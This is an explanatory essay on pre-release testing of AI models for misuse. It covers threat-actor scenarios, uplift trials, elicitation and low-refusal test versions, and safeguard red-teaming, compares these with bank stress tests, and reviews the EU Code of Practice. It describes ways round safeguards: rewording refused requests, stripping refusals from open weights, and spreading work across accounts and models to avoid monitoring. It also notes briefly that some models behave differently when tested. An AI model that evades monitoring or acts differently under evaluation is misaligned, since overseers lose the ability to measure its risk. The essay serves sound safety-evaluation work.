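# Testing AI systems for misuse before release, including extreme but plausible risks

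## What a misuse test before release has to show

Before releasing a powerful AI model, a company tries to find out how people could use it to do serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run such tests themselves, and some also give government institutes and outside specialists early access. Most tests cover a few severe dangers, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyber attacks. Depending on the results, the developer may release the model as planned, add protections, restrict who gets it, or delay the release.

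Testers first write a scenario that describes how a person with bad intentions could cause a harm. They then measure whether the model can supply the ability that the scenario requires, and check whether safeguards, such as refusals and filters, keep that ability out of the person's reach. Finally, they estimate the remaining risk, and the developer decides whether to release the model. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an early error undermines all the later ones. For example, if the scenario depends on an ability that every plausible attacker already has, measuring that ability precisely does not help the developer decide.

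The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines in its second public draft, is the closest thing to an official account of this chain. Its steps resemble risk management in other engineering fields. But the methods are new, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to apply them to the most advanced models.

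### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute bases its definition of misuse risk on that intent, measures the risk by the probability and size of the harm, and excludes accidents. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient suffers, that is an accident because nobody intended the harm.

A third case has become more pressing as developers build agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. An agent may break into a computer although nobody asked it to. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies in October 2026 defined an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the action counts as instructed, so it falls under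 misuse.

Testing for misuse requires a different design from testing whether an agent departs from its task unprompted. A misuse test needs a tester who imitates a person with a harmful goal, and it examines the barriers between that person and the model. In the second case, there is no malicious user to screen out. Both dangers can still involve the same ability, so measuring a model's hacking skill helps assess both.

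### The scenario and its actor

A usable scenario specifies the actor, the target, the steps, the AI's role and the harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a similar description a threat profile. In its report on cyber risk, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also asks for the attacker's techniques and the weaknesses exploited.

Suppose two people with a few thousand dollars want a mid-sized engineering firm to pay a false supplier invoice. They must find out who supplies the firm and who approves its payments, set up a convincing email address, correspond for several weeks until somebody accepts new bank details, and move the money before the bank reacts. A new model could do the research and write the emails, but it could not easily provide the bank account. The firm would lose perhaps $150,000, and the total would be far larger if the pair ran the same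 scheme on many firms at once. Meta has a real threshold of this type. The Frontier Model Forum lists widespread economic damage through scaled, long-form fraud among the outcomes that Meta's safety framework covers.

Breaking the path to harm into steps shows where the model matters. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, harm usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. If the engineering firm phones every supplier before changing bank details, a better letter does little to help the fraudsters.

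The actor matters just as much, because the test is meant to measure uplift, which is how much more somebody can do with the AI than with the means they already had. A professional fraud ring employs good writers and would gain mostly speed, while two beginners who write poor English might gain an ability they lacked entirely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from experience that the concept of uplift is clear only within a risk model that describes the actor, their motives and their resources.

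*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing threat actors, each with four or five tiers. Zhang designed them for CBRN and cyber threats, but they also fit the fraud pair.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The invented fraud pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Achieves what experts thought impossible | Lowest tier |
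| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the basic idea of invoice fraud |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution of 100 or more people | Lowest tier |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | Lowest tier |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $1,000 to $50,000 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | One to six months |

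Developers rarely describe the expected attacker in detail. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic described a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on the attacker's patience and budget, so two laboratories that choose different numbers will report scores that look comparable but are not.

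### Three ways to measure ability

Automated tasks are the cheapest method. Testers give the model questions or small jobs, and a program scores the results. Zhang cites LAB-Bench, with more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and a virology test of 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. In cyber security, the tasks include puzzles in which the model must break into a practice machine, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Anyone with access can repeat these tests and compare models. However, the answers may have been in the model's training data, and strong models all reach the top of the scale. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that cyber ranges may contain no defenders. For the invented fraud, an automated test could count how often the model finds the person who approves payments, but it would not show whether that person believes the letter.

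Low scores can still make further testing unnecessary. If a model fails at a subtask essential to the attack, it will probably fail at the whole task. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore suggests starting with inexpensive tests and running more expensive ones when the results are worrying or unclear.

In red-teaming, an expert plays the adversary. A former fraud investigator could work with the model for a week, abandon approaches that lead nowhere and find one that nobody had thought to put in a question set. That freedom makes the results hard to repeat, because they depend on who took part and what time and tools they had. A team that finds nothing may have missed a way to misuse the model.

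Human uplift trials measure how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. The organisers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, usually with ordinary internet search in both groups. Because the assignment is random, a sufficiently large difference in results can be attributed to the model. Suppose 200 volunteers try to persuade role-players at a fictional firm to approve a false invoice. If 10 of the 100 volunteers without the model succeed, and 25 of the 100 with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. With only ten people in each group, similar success rates could easily be due to chance. Even the larger trial gives a *p*-value of about 0.005, right at the limit that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets for new causal claims.

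Misuse trials are often small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies that include two biology laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, neither of which established an effect. Another study gave 57 novices computer-based tasks and found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. These results are compatible because answering questions at a screen and handling materials at a bench are different skills, and the small trials could have missed a real effect.

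Randomised trials can also mislead. Participants in the control group may secretly use AI, the developer may update the model halfway through, and the task may be a narrow substitute for the real one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. Trials can also overstate the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* points out that organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a criminal would have to find alone.

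### Drawing out what the model can do

A model's score depends heavily on how well testers draw out its full ability. This work, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model plan and retry, more computing time per answer, or further training on the task (fine-tuning). Testers who skip it can underestimate what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant adversary could realistically manage and allowing for later improvement, because users often discover better techniques within months of a release.

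Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. A model that could solve 80 of 100 tasks but declines 90 of them will score 10 at most, and automatic grading cannot distinguish unwillingness from inability. An attacker who rewords the requests may get the model to do the tasks it refused in testing. Developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, with reduced safety training and sometimes extra training in the dangerous skill. They also give such versions to governments. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed.

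A high score in this condition shows what the model could do for someone who got past every barrier. The difficulty of getting past those barriers is measured separately.

### Testing the safeguards and deciding

The testers switch the safeguards back on for that measurement. These may include trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, checks on accounts, and limits on who can use certain functions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises giving a red team a defined goal that is no harder than the real harmful outcome. If the team has less time than a real attacker, the organisers should compensate, for instance by dividing the task into pieces. Otherwise, if the team fails because it ran out of time, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

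Fraud is hard to safeguard against in this case because a polite note about new bank details is normal business correspondence. Refusing to write all such notes would annoy thousands of honest users. A monitor that detects one account writing in the name of forty suppliers would probably work better.

Suppose the red team concludes that the safeguards would stop 80 of 100 would-be fraudsters from using the model. Each of the 100 would otherwise have approached one firm, with 10 successes among them. The 80 whom the safeguards stop carry on as before and succeed 8 times. The other 20 succeed at the higher rate of 25 percent, which adds 5, for a total of 13. That seems tolerable. But the model also writes quickly, and each of the 20 might now correspond with ten firms at once. Then they succeed 50 times, and the total rises from 10 to 58. The uplift trial measured success per attempt and missed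 the growth in attempts. (All these figures are invented. Real numerical risk estimates need many more inputs, each uncertain.)

A developer with this result could limit automated email to verified businesses, release the model to a small group first, or delay it. Many developers also commit in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute proposes a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the released model may actually pose, since attackers keep learning after the tests end. The margin should be wider where the harm is more serious or less certain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects safeguard tests to a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence supports release.

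Much depends on such an argument, because test results are better evidence of danger than of safety. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. A successful attack proves that the attack is possible, but when an attack fails, a different prompt, a better team or a larger trial might still have succeeded.

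### Models that anyone can download

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can repair a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy them, run the model privately and train the refusals away, and no one can recall the copies.

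The test must therefore assume that the safeguards will be gone. A low-refusal version then shows what people will have, and testers should also try fine-tuning the model for harm. The fraud pair's lack of skill offers little protection, since one capable person can strip the safeguards from a model and share the result with everyone. In the invented figures, all 100 fraudsters then write to ten firms each with a 25 percent success rate, and successes rise from 58 to 250. Only barriers outside the model remain, such as the firm's telephone call to its supplier.

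Releasing a model's weights has benefits, including cheaper research and less concentration of power, so developers need not withhold them. But unlike a hosted release, an open-weight release cannot be undone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests offering a model as a hosted service first to observe its effects. Developers also cannot assume that open models are too weak to matter. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

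### No history, and no model alone

Testers can check and correct their estimates of fraud by comparing them with real losses recorded by police and banks. They have little or no such data for an engineered pandemic, or for a cyber attack that disables several essential services at once. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers work with government agencies, which know more about hostile groups, but even these agencies have no records of events that have never happened. Testers must therefore choose scenarios that are "extreme but plausible", meaning far outside ordinary experience but with a causal path that informed people can defend. Such unlikely, severe outcomes may make up much of the total risk, although estimates of them are the hardest to check.

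The other difficulty is that a laboratory usually tests one model, whereas an attacker may combine several. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at ideas but poor at implementation, and another with the opposite strengths. Together they may complete a harmful task that neither could complete in its own test. An attacker can also combine tools and accounts. The fraud pair could have a carefully guarded model research the firm's suppliers, which looks like market research, and an open-weight model write the letters. If they then sent the letters from forty email accounts, no provider would see more than a few ordinary messages.

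## Bank stress tests and the choice of extreme but plausible scenarios

Financial regulators used the phrase "extreme but plausible" well before AI developers needed it. They faced a similar problem. A bank has to be ready for a crisis worse than those in its records, but it can't prepare for everything, so somebody must decide how much worse. Regulators handle this with stress tests, which describe a disaster in detail and estimate what it would do to a firm.

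### The rule for clearing houses

The phrase "extreme but plausible" appears in the international rules for clearing houses, also called central counterparties. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer in a market. If one member goes bankrupt, the clearing house must still honour its contracts with the others, so it replaces the bankrupt member's trades at the current price and bears any loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, explains in its *Recommendations for Central Counterparties* that this loss depends on how much prices swing, how much time has passed since the trade, and how large the positions are. A clearing house therefore needed enough money to survive the default of the member to which it had the largest exposure, in "extreme but plausible market conditions".

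*Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012) kept the phrase "extreme but plausible". It was issued by CPSS (now CPMI), a committee of central banks, and IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. The usual standard has become stricter. *Why Is a CCP failure very unlikely?* (McLaughlin and Berndsen, 2021) describes it as "cover 2": the clearing house (CCP) should generally withstand the simultaneous default of its two largest members.

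Suppose a hypothetical clearing house has three large members and tests itself against two scenarios. If interest rates jumped, the members' defaults would cost it £900 million, £700 million and £400 million beyond the collateral they have posted. If oil prices collapsed, they would cost it £300 million, £800 million and £1 billion. The clearing house must be able to cover the two largest losses in either scenario. These total £1.6 billion in the first and £1.8 billion in the second, so it needs £1.8 billion. If a regulator then persuades it that a third scenario, in which the two largest losses total £3 billion, is also plausible, it needs another £1.2 billion.

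A lot of money therefore depends on what counts as "plausible", and no formula defines it. *Principles for CCP Stress Testing*, by CME Group, which runs a clearing house, says the answer depends on a number of factors. The 2012 principles narrow the choice somewhat. A clearing house must include the largest price swings on record, which set a minimum because they are plausible by virtue of having happened. It must also add forward-looking scenarios, which it chooses by judgement. It runs the tests daily with standard assumptions, reviews the scenarios and assumptions at least monthly (more often when markets become volatile), and validates the whole risk model at least once a year.

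Some danger remains beyond the extreme but plausible scenarios. McLaughlin and Berndsen call it the "extreme-and-implausible" case, in which the clearing house uses up all the money set aside for defaults.

The Bank of England often says "severe but plausible" instead of "extreme but plausible". In 2026 it used the phrase for an imagined global supply and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession, and for cyber attacks on banks. Neither phrase has an agreed probability, so although "extreme" sounds worse than "severe", readers need to compare the numbers in the scenarios to judge which of two tests is harder.

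### From a shock to a loss

The designers of a bank stress test first choose a shock, usually one that would hit a weakness they already worry about. They set its severity by looking at how far unemployment, house prices and interest rates moved in past recessions, and which of them moved together, and then adjust for ways the next crisis might be worse. Every bank receives the same scenario, because otherwise a bank could look strong just because it had assumed a milder recession than its competitors.

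Each bank then estimates how the scenario would affect its assets. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and £100 billion of assets after weighting them for risk, so its capital ratio is 14 percent. It has lent £150 billion in mortgages and £30 billion to businesses. In the scenario, 2 percent of the mortgages default and the bank loses a fifth of each, which costs it £0.6 billion. Ten percent of the business loans default and the bank loses half of each, which costs another £1.5 billion. Its traders lose £1.9 billion as markets fall. The losses total £4 billion, the bank earns £1 billion over the same period, and its capital falls to £11 billion. If we ignore changes in the risk weights, its capital ratio drops to 11 percent. The bank passes comfortably if the pass mark is 7 percent.

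A real test covers several years and thousands of positions, but the logic is the same. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes annexes with each bank's projected loan and trading losses in that year's test. Outsiders can therefore see which losses drove a bank's result, although they still have to ask whether the regulators chose the right scenario.

### Dexia

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published the results of a stress test of 90 banks. A bank passed if its best-quality capital stayed above 5 percent of its risk-weighted assets throughout a hypothetical two-year recession. Eight banks fell short. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, finished the test at 10.4 percent.

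Less than three months later, Dexia was asking for a rescue. In October, Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

The scenario had two large gaps. It included falling prices for government bonds but no default by a euro-area government. Banks marked down the bonds they held for trading but only had to set aside moderate provisions for the much larger amounts they meant to keep until maturity. In March 2012, private holders of Greek government bonds lost more than half of the face value. An official test that assumed a Greek default would have embarrassed governments that were promising to prevent one, which probably made a default hard to include, however plausible it looked.

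The other gap mattered more for Dexia. The exercise measured whether banks would have enough capital, but a bank can run out of cash while its capital ratio still looks healthy. The exercise raised banks' borrowing costs but did not test what would happen if lenders stopped lending. Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing that it had to renew constantly. During the summer its lenders pulled back, and falling interest rates forced it to hand over more and more cash as collateral on its hedging contracts.

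The Authority had never presented the exercise as a test of liquidity, however, and it published each bank's holdings of government bonds so that sceptical analysts could assume a default and calculate the losses themselves. The following April, CPSS-IOSCO's principles included simultaneous pressure in funding and asset markets among the scenarios that clearing houses must consider, which is fairly close to what happened to Dexia.

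### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test turns the procedure round. The testers assume that the firm has failed and ask what could have brought it there.

The invented bank fails the test when its ratio falls to 7 percent, which would mean losing £7 billion of capital. Since it earns £1 billion, its losses would have to reach £8 billion, exactly twice those in the scenario. The staff then look for combinations of events that would cause losses that large. Perhaps business defaults would have to triple while the trading desk loses twice as much, or perhaps a single borrower is so large that its bankruptcy would cause half the losses. They should also try other definitions of failure. Anyone who had started from "Dexia cannot repay its lenders on Friday" would have identified short-term borrowing as a weakness almost at once, although this is easy to say with hindsight.

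The method suits AI misuse because it does not have to start from a list of known attacks. In the earlier example, two fraudsters wanted an engineering firm to pay a false invoice. A tester could start with the outcome "forty firms pay false invoices in one month, and no AI provider notices" and work backwards. If no provider noticed, no single account can have sent much suspicious material, so the pair must have spread the work over many accounts or several models. A tester who started from one model and a list of forbidden requests might never consider that possibility.

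A reverse test, however, does little to show how likely its scenarios are. With enough imagination, one can devise a scenario in which any bank fails, so somebody still has to decide which scenarios deserve money and attention.

### Exercises in which somebody reacts

An ordinary stress test examines how each bank would fare in a recession, without accounting for how firms react to each other. Suppose ten funds each need £1 billion in cash and plan to sell government bonds to raise it. Each plan is sensible by itself, but if dealers can absorb only £4 billion of bonds that week, the price drops, lenders demand more collateral from all ten funds, and the funds have to sell still more.

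The Bank of England looks for such effects in its system-wide exploratory scenario. Its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, has described such exercises as simulations with several rounds, in which firms learn what others have done and respond. The current exercise traces how a global downturn would spread through private markets to asset managers, investors and banks. It is only the UK's second exercise of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). They may be rare partly because they take a lot of work, since many firms have to work out their responses again in each round.

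CBEST, the Bank's testing framework for cyber attacks, relies on intelligence about real attackers. Specialists first study which groups would want to attack a particular firm and how they usually work. Testers then imitate those groups against the firm's live systems, without most of its staff knowing about the test. The scenario sets a goal, but the testers can change their route when a defence stops them. The test produces a list of weaknesses to repair and evidence about whether the defenders noticed anything.

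CBEST examines one firm at a time. The Bank also runs a Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test to examine how disruption at firms after a successful attack would affect payments and other services the public needs.

### AI in the Bank of England's scenarios

Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank conduct AI-specific stress tests, and accused it of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate AI test. She said the Bank would analyse a range of AI scenarios, use them to inform its existing exercises, and add AI to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers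 use new AI technologies.

The letter also described simulations of AI trading agents. The Bank wants to know when such agents would "herd", meaning all sell at once because they interpret the same news the same way. The simulations are relevant to misuse testing because they show what happens when several models act in one market, which a test of a single model cannot show. Herding itself is not misuse, since nobody intends the harm.

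Parliament published the letter on 16 April, a week after Anthropic launched its Mythos model. Experts thought the model's coding ability could help people find and exploit security flaws. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, thought Anthropic might have managed to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

By the summer the Bank was more worried about many firms being disrupted at once. In her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) urged authorities to "place higher likelihood on simultaneous multi-firm disruption" and to improve the tools for testing its effects beforehand. Attackers could cause such disruption by exploiting a flaw in software that many banks use. Defenders could also cause it, because AI is uncovering so many flaws that firms must install fixes in a hurry. A bad fix can stop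 computers around the world, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Breeden asked whether important firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines, or even take over one another's basic functions.

Bailey repeated the warning internationally in a letter at the end of August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 crisis. He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption across several firms or the technology they share (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). In November, UK regulators turned one of Breeden's questions into draft guidance. They expect firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted (The Paypers, *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*).

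On 26 November, the Bank announced that its next Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, in 2027, will include a scenario about the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents, and it is updating CBEST to keep up with what attackers can now do. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that this is partly because recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual AI agents and groups of them. It is still undecided whether AI will also be the subject of the next system-wide exercise. In October, unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that it was one option and that the Bank had decided nothing.

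All these exercises test the possible victims of an attack. They can show that a payment system would be down for three days, which helps AI developers estimate harm, but they cannot show whether a particular model would make the attack possible. The Bank depends on tests of the models themselves for that. Breeden wants central banks to draw on the work of AI security institutes. She also noted that some models behave differently when someone is testing them, a difficulty that does not arise with recessions.

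### What carries over to AI misuse

Developers who write misuse scenarios, as a European code of practice now calls for, can copy several of these habits. They can make their scenarios at least as severe as the worst recorded incidents and add forward-looking ones. They can decide in advance what they must do after a bad result, as the clearing houses do, and they can review their scenarios on a schedule. A monthly review may be reasonable for AI, since a new model changed the discussion in the two weeks between Breeden's letter and its publication.

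The way banks calculate losses is hard to apply to AI. The invented bank knew that it had £30 billion of business loans, and it could use decades of records to estimate what share might default in a recession. An AI developer does not know how many people would attempt a given crime with its model, how many of them would have attempted it anyway, or how much the victims would lose. For an attack without precedent, the developer has to ask experts to estimate nearly every number, and a precise total can hide how uncertain those estimates are.

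Capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, whether a housing crash, a trade war or a dishonest trader. A regulator can therefore imagine the wrong recession and still make banks safer, provided the imagined losses are large enough. Dexia's trouble, however, was of a kind that capital does not cure. AI safeguards are more specific than capital. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does nothing against invoice fraud, and may not even block the same questions in a different wording. AI developers therefore depend much more on having thought of the right scenario, and they need a wider range of scenarios than a bank does.

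People who misuse AI can adapt to a developer's safeguards, whereas a recession does not adapt to a stress test. The housing market will not fall 40 percent because a regulator published a scenario with a 30 percent fall. But if a developer tests for one account that writes in the name of forty suppliers, and then blocks such accounts, fraudsters can open forty accounts or move to a model without the block. The safeguard makes the tested scenario less likely and another one more likely, so the developer cannot work out the remaining risk just by subtracting the harm it has prevented. CBEST comes closest to accounting for this adaptation, because its testers may change their route during the attack. But they stop when the exercise ends, while a criminal can come back next month with a better model.

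## The European Code of Practice and its duty to write risk scenarios

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write their own scenarios of serious harm, test their models against them, and release a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. In a bank stress test, by contrast, the regulator writes the scenario and gives every bank the same one. The companies' commitments are in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

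### Who has to follow it

The binding rules are in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warn that hundreds of models may pass the limit within a few years.

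These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they are doing so, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default one. Companies that don't sign have to convince the Commission in another way. The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to the briefing *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter and that Meta did not sign any of it.

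### From a list of risks to a release decision

Under Measure 2.1, a developer must first identify the systemic risks that its model could cause, considering five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). It must also take past incidents and near misses into account. Every developer has to include four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control, which falls outside misuse, means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down the model.

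Measure 2.2 then requires the developer to write "appropriate" scenarios for every risk on the list. The measure is one sentence long, with no list of the fields a scenario should contain, no minimum number of scenarios and no example. The glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk "might materialise".

The scenarios matter because the tests depend on them. Measure 3.2 and its appendix require "state of the art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for abilities that nobody predicted. Testers must put at least as much effort and skill into elicitation as the misuse actors in the scenario could, so a scenario about a skilled gang with three months requires much more than one about two beginners. The Code gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The developer must also test its safeguards under attack. It must bring in independent evaluators too,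 unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

Under Measures 3.3 and 3.4, the developer uses the scenarios to work out how the harm could happen, and then estimates its probability and severity. The estimates can be numbers or grades such as "moderate".

The decision comes under Measures 4.1 and 4.2. The developer has already defined tiers, which are measurable levels of risk based mainly on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer compares the model with these tiers and adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers missed part of its ability, or the safeguards fail. In a hypothetical case, a tier begins at 50 percent on a set of hard cyber tasks, and the model solves 35 percent. Users of the company's earlier models got about 10 points more out of them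 than its testers had, and a planned new tool should add another 10. Adding both brings the model to 55 percent, so the developer should treat the tier as reached. The Code has no formula for the margin, so a developer that allowed only 5 points for each would arrive at 45 percent and stay below the tier.

If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the whole process. If it finds the risk acceptable, it can release the model without anyone's permission. The developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies, by the day of release. The report can arrive up to 15 working days later if the AI Office trusts the company and has an interim version. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months.

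### How the appendix steers the choice

Appendix 1 is more helpful to developers choosing scenarios than Measure 2.2, because its descriptions of the four specified risks contain parts of a scenario. For cyber offence, it mentions large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical systems, which a model could contribute to by letting less skilled people carry them out or by increasing the damage. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

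The appendix also lists characteristics that make a risk more systemic. The harm may spread quickly, set off further failures, or be hard to reverse, and a few people may be able to hurt many. The risk may also grow with the model's abilities or its number of users.

In one possible attack, criminals lock the records of a single hospital, which restores them from a backup four days later. In another, a handful of criminals tamper with an update to software that sixty hospitals use. The second attack reaches all sixty almost at once, and the hospitals cannot easily send patients to each other. A developer with time to study only one of these attacks should choose the second, even if it is much less likely.

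However, the Code doesn't require a developer to write a scenario that displays each of the characteristics, which are there to help it decide which risks are systemic. Unlike the clearing-house rules, the Code also doesn't use the words "extreme but plausible" or require a developer to include the worst recorded event. The closest thing is a recital on the precautionary principle, under which signatories should extrapolate current trends when the science is incomplete.

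Developers have more freedom to decide which systemic risks to list beyond the four specified ones. The invoice fraud from the earlier example could qualify if a model made it possible on an enormous scale, since the appendix mentions economic security, but developers might disagree about whether to include it.

### Interconnected systems

The Code applies to models. One of its recitals states that it does not apply to AI systems, the products people build from models, but that signatories assessing a model should also consider the software around it and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Without that provision, the Code would exclude much of the danger that comes from combining a model with other software and computing power.

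Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including tools that give a model access to other AI models, the ability to run many copies in parallel, interactions with other AI systems, and a tendency to collude with other models. A developer who takes the list seriously would test more than one copy in one conversation.

The elicitation rule probably goes further. If the attackers in a scenario would use a second company's model for requests that the first one refuses, testers who match those attackers should do so too. This is an inference, since no measure explicitly requires a test with a competitor's model. A developer cannot foresee every combination of models, but it can foresee that people will use open-weight ones.

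### A cyber scenario written out

The Code provides no template for risk scenarios, but its later measures show what information a useful scenario must contain. The following example is invented.

| Field | The scenario | What the developer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five criminals, two of them competent programmers, with €50,000 and three months | Deciding how hard to work on elicitation |
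| Target | The maker of patient-record software used in 60 hospitals | Building a realistic practice network |
| Steps | Find an unknown flaw, enter the company's network, tamper with an update, lock the records, demand a ransom | Dividing the attack into tasks that can be tested |
| Means without the model | Can buy stolen passwords and ransomware, but cannot find new flaws | Measuring uplift |
| The AI's part | Twenty copies search for flaws at once and write the attack code; an open-weight model handles refused requests | Choosing tools, number of copies and second model |
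| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring across accounts, identity checks for advanced cyber functions | Testing them under attack |
| Harm | 60 hospitals without records for 14 days at €500,000 each per day, or €420 million, plus injuries from delayed treatment | Estimating severity |
| Likelihood | A range from several experts, with their reasons | Estimating probability |
| Reasons to reopen it | A new tool, a similar real attack, or a way round the safeguards | Updating the report |

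METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies' safety frameworks. It includes sample wording for scenarios and risk tiers that is more detailed than the Code requires, and METR says the Code doesn't prescribe this wording.

The developer needs the "means without the model" row to measure uplift, though it is easy to leave out. The developer should also keep the twenty copies in the test, because the number of attempts matters here as it did in the invoice fraud.

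### How much harm is enough

The Code sets no threshold, in deaths or money, above which harm counts as systemic, but two American states do use numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 people but the same sum of money. Later amendments largely brought it into line with California's definition.

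At €420 million, the hospital scenario falls short of the $1 billion threshold, so whether it counts under these laws would depend on how many patients were seriously harmed. Even then, it might not meet California's definition, which covers a cyber attack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, because five people are directing this one. The Code's description of cyber offence has no such condition and easily covers the scenario. Numerical thresholds are still useful to scenario writers because they make it harder to call a disaster minor. But a threshold for single incidents can miss harm that builds up through thousands of small ones, such as false invoices.

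### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

Measure 2.2 leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the developer, who wants to release the model. The developer might write a single sentence about criminals attacking infrastructure and call that appropriate. It could also influence the result by choosing which attackers to consider. The model appears to make little difference if the attackers are complete beginners, who may fail even with its help, or a national intelligence agency, which may succeed without it. The dangerous cases probably involve attackers with abilities between these extremes, like the five criminals.

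The rule for models that are "similarly safe" to an older one gives developers another incentive not to think of new risk scenarios. A developer can skip independent evaluation of such a model if, among other conditions, it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, so the exemption should not cover a big advance. But a model with similar scores and new tools could still create a new path to harm.

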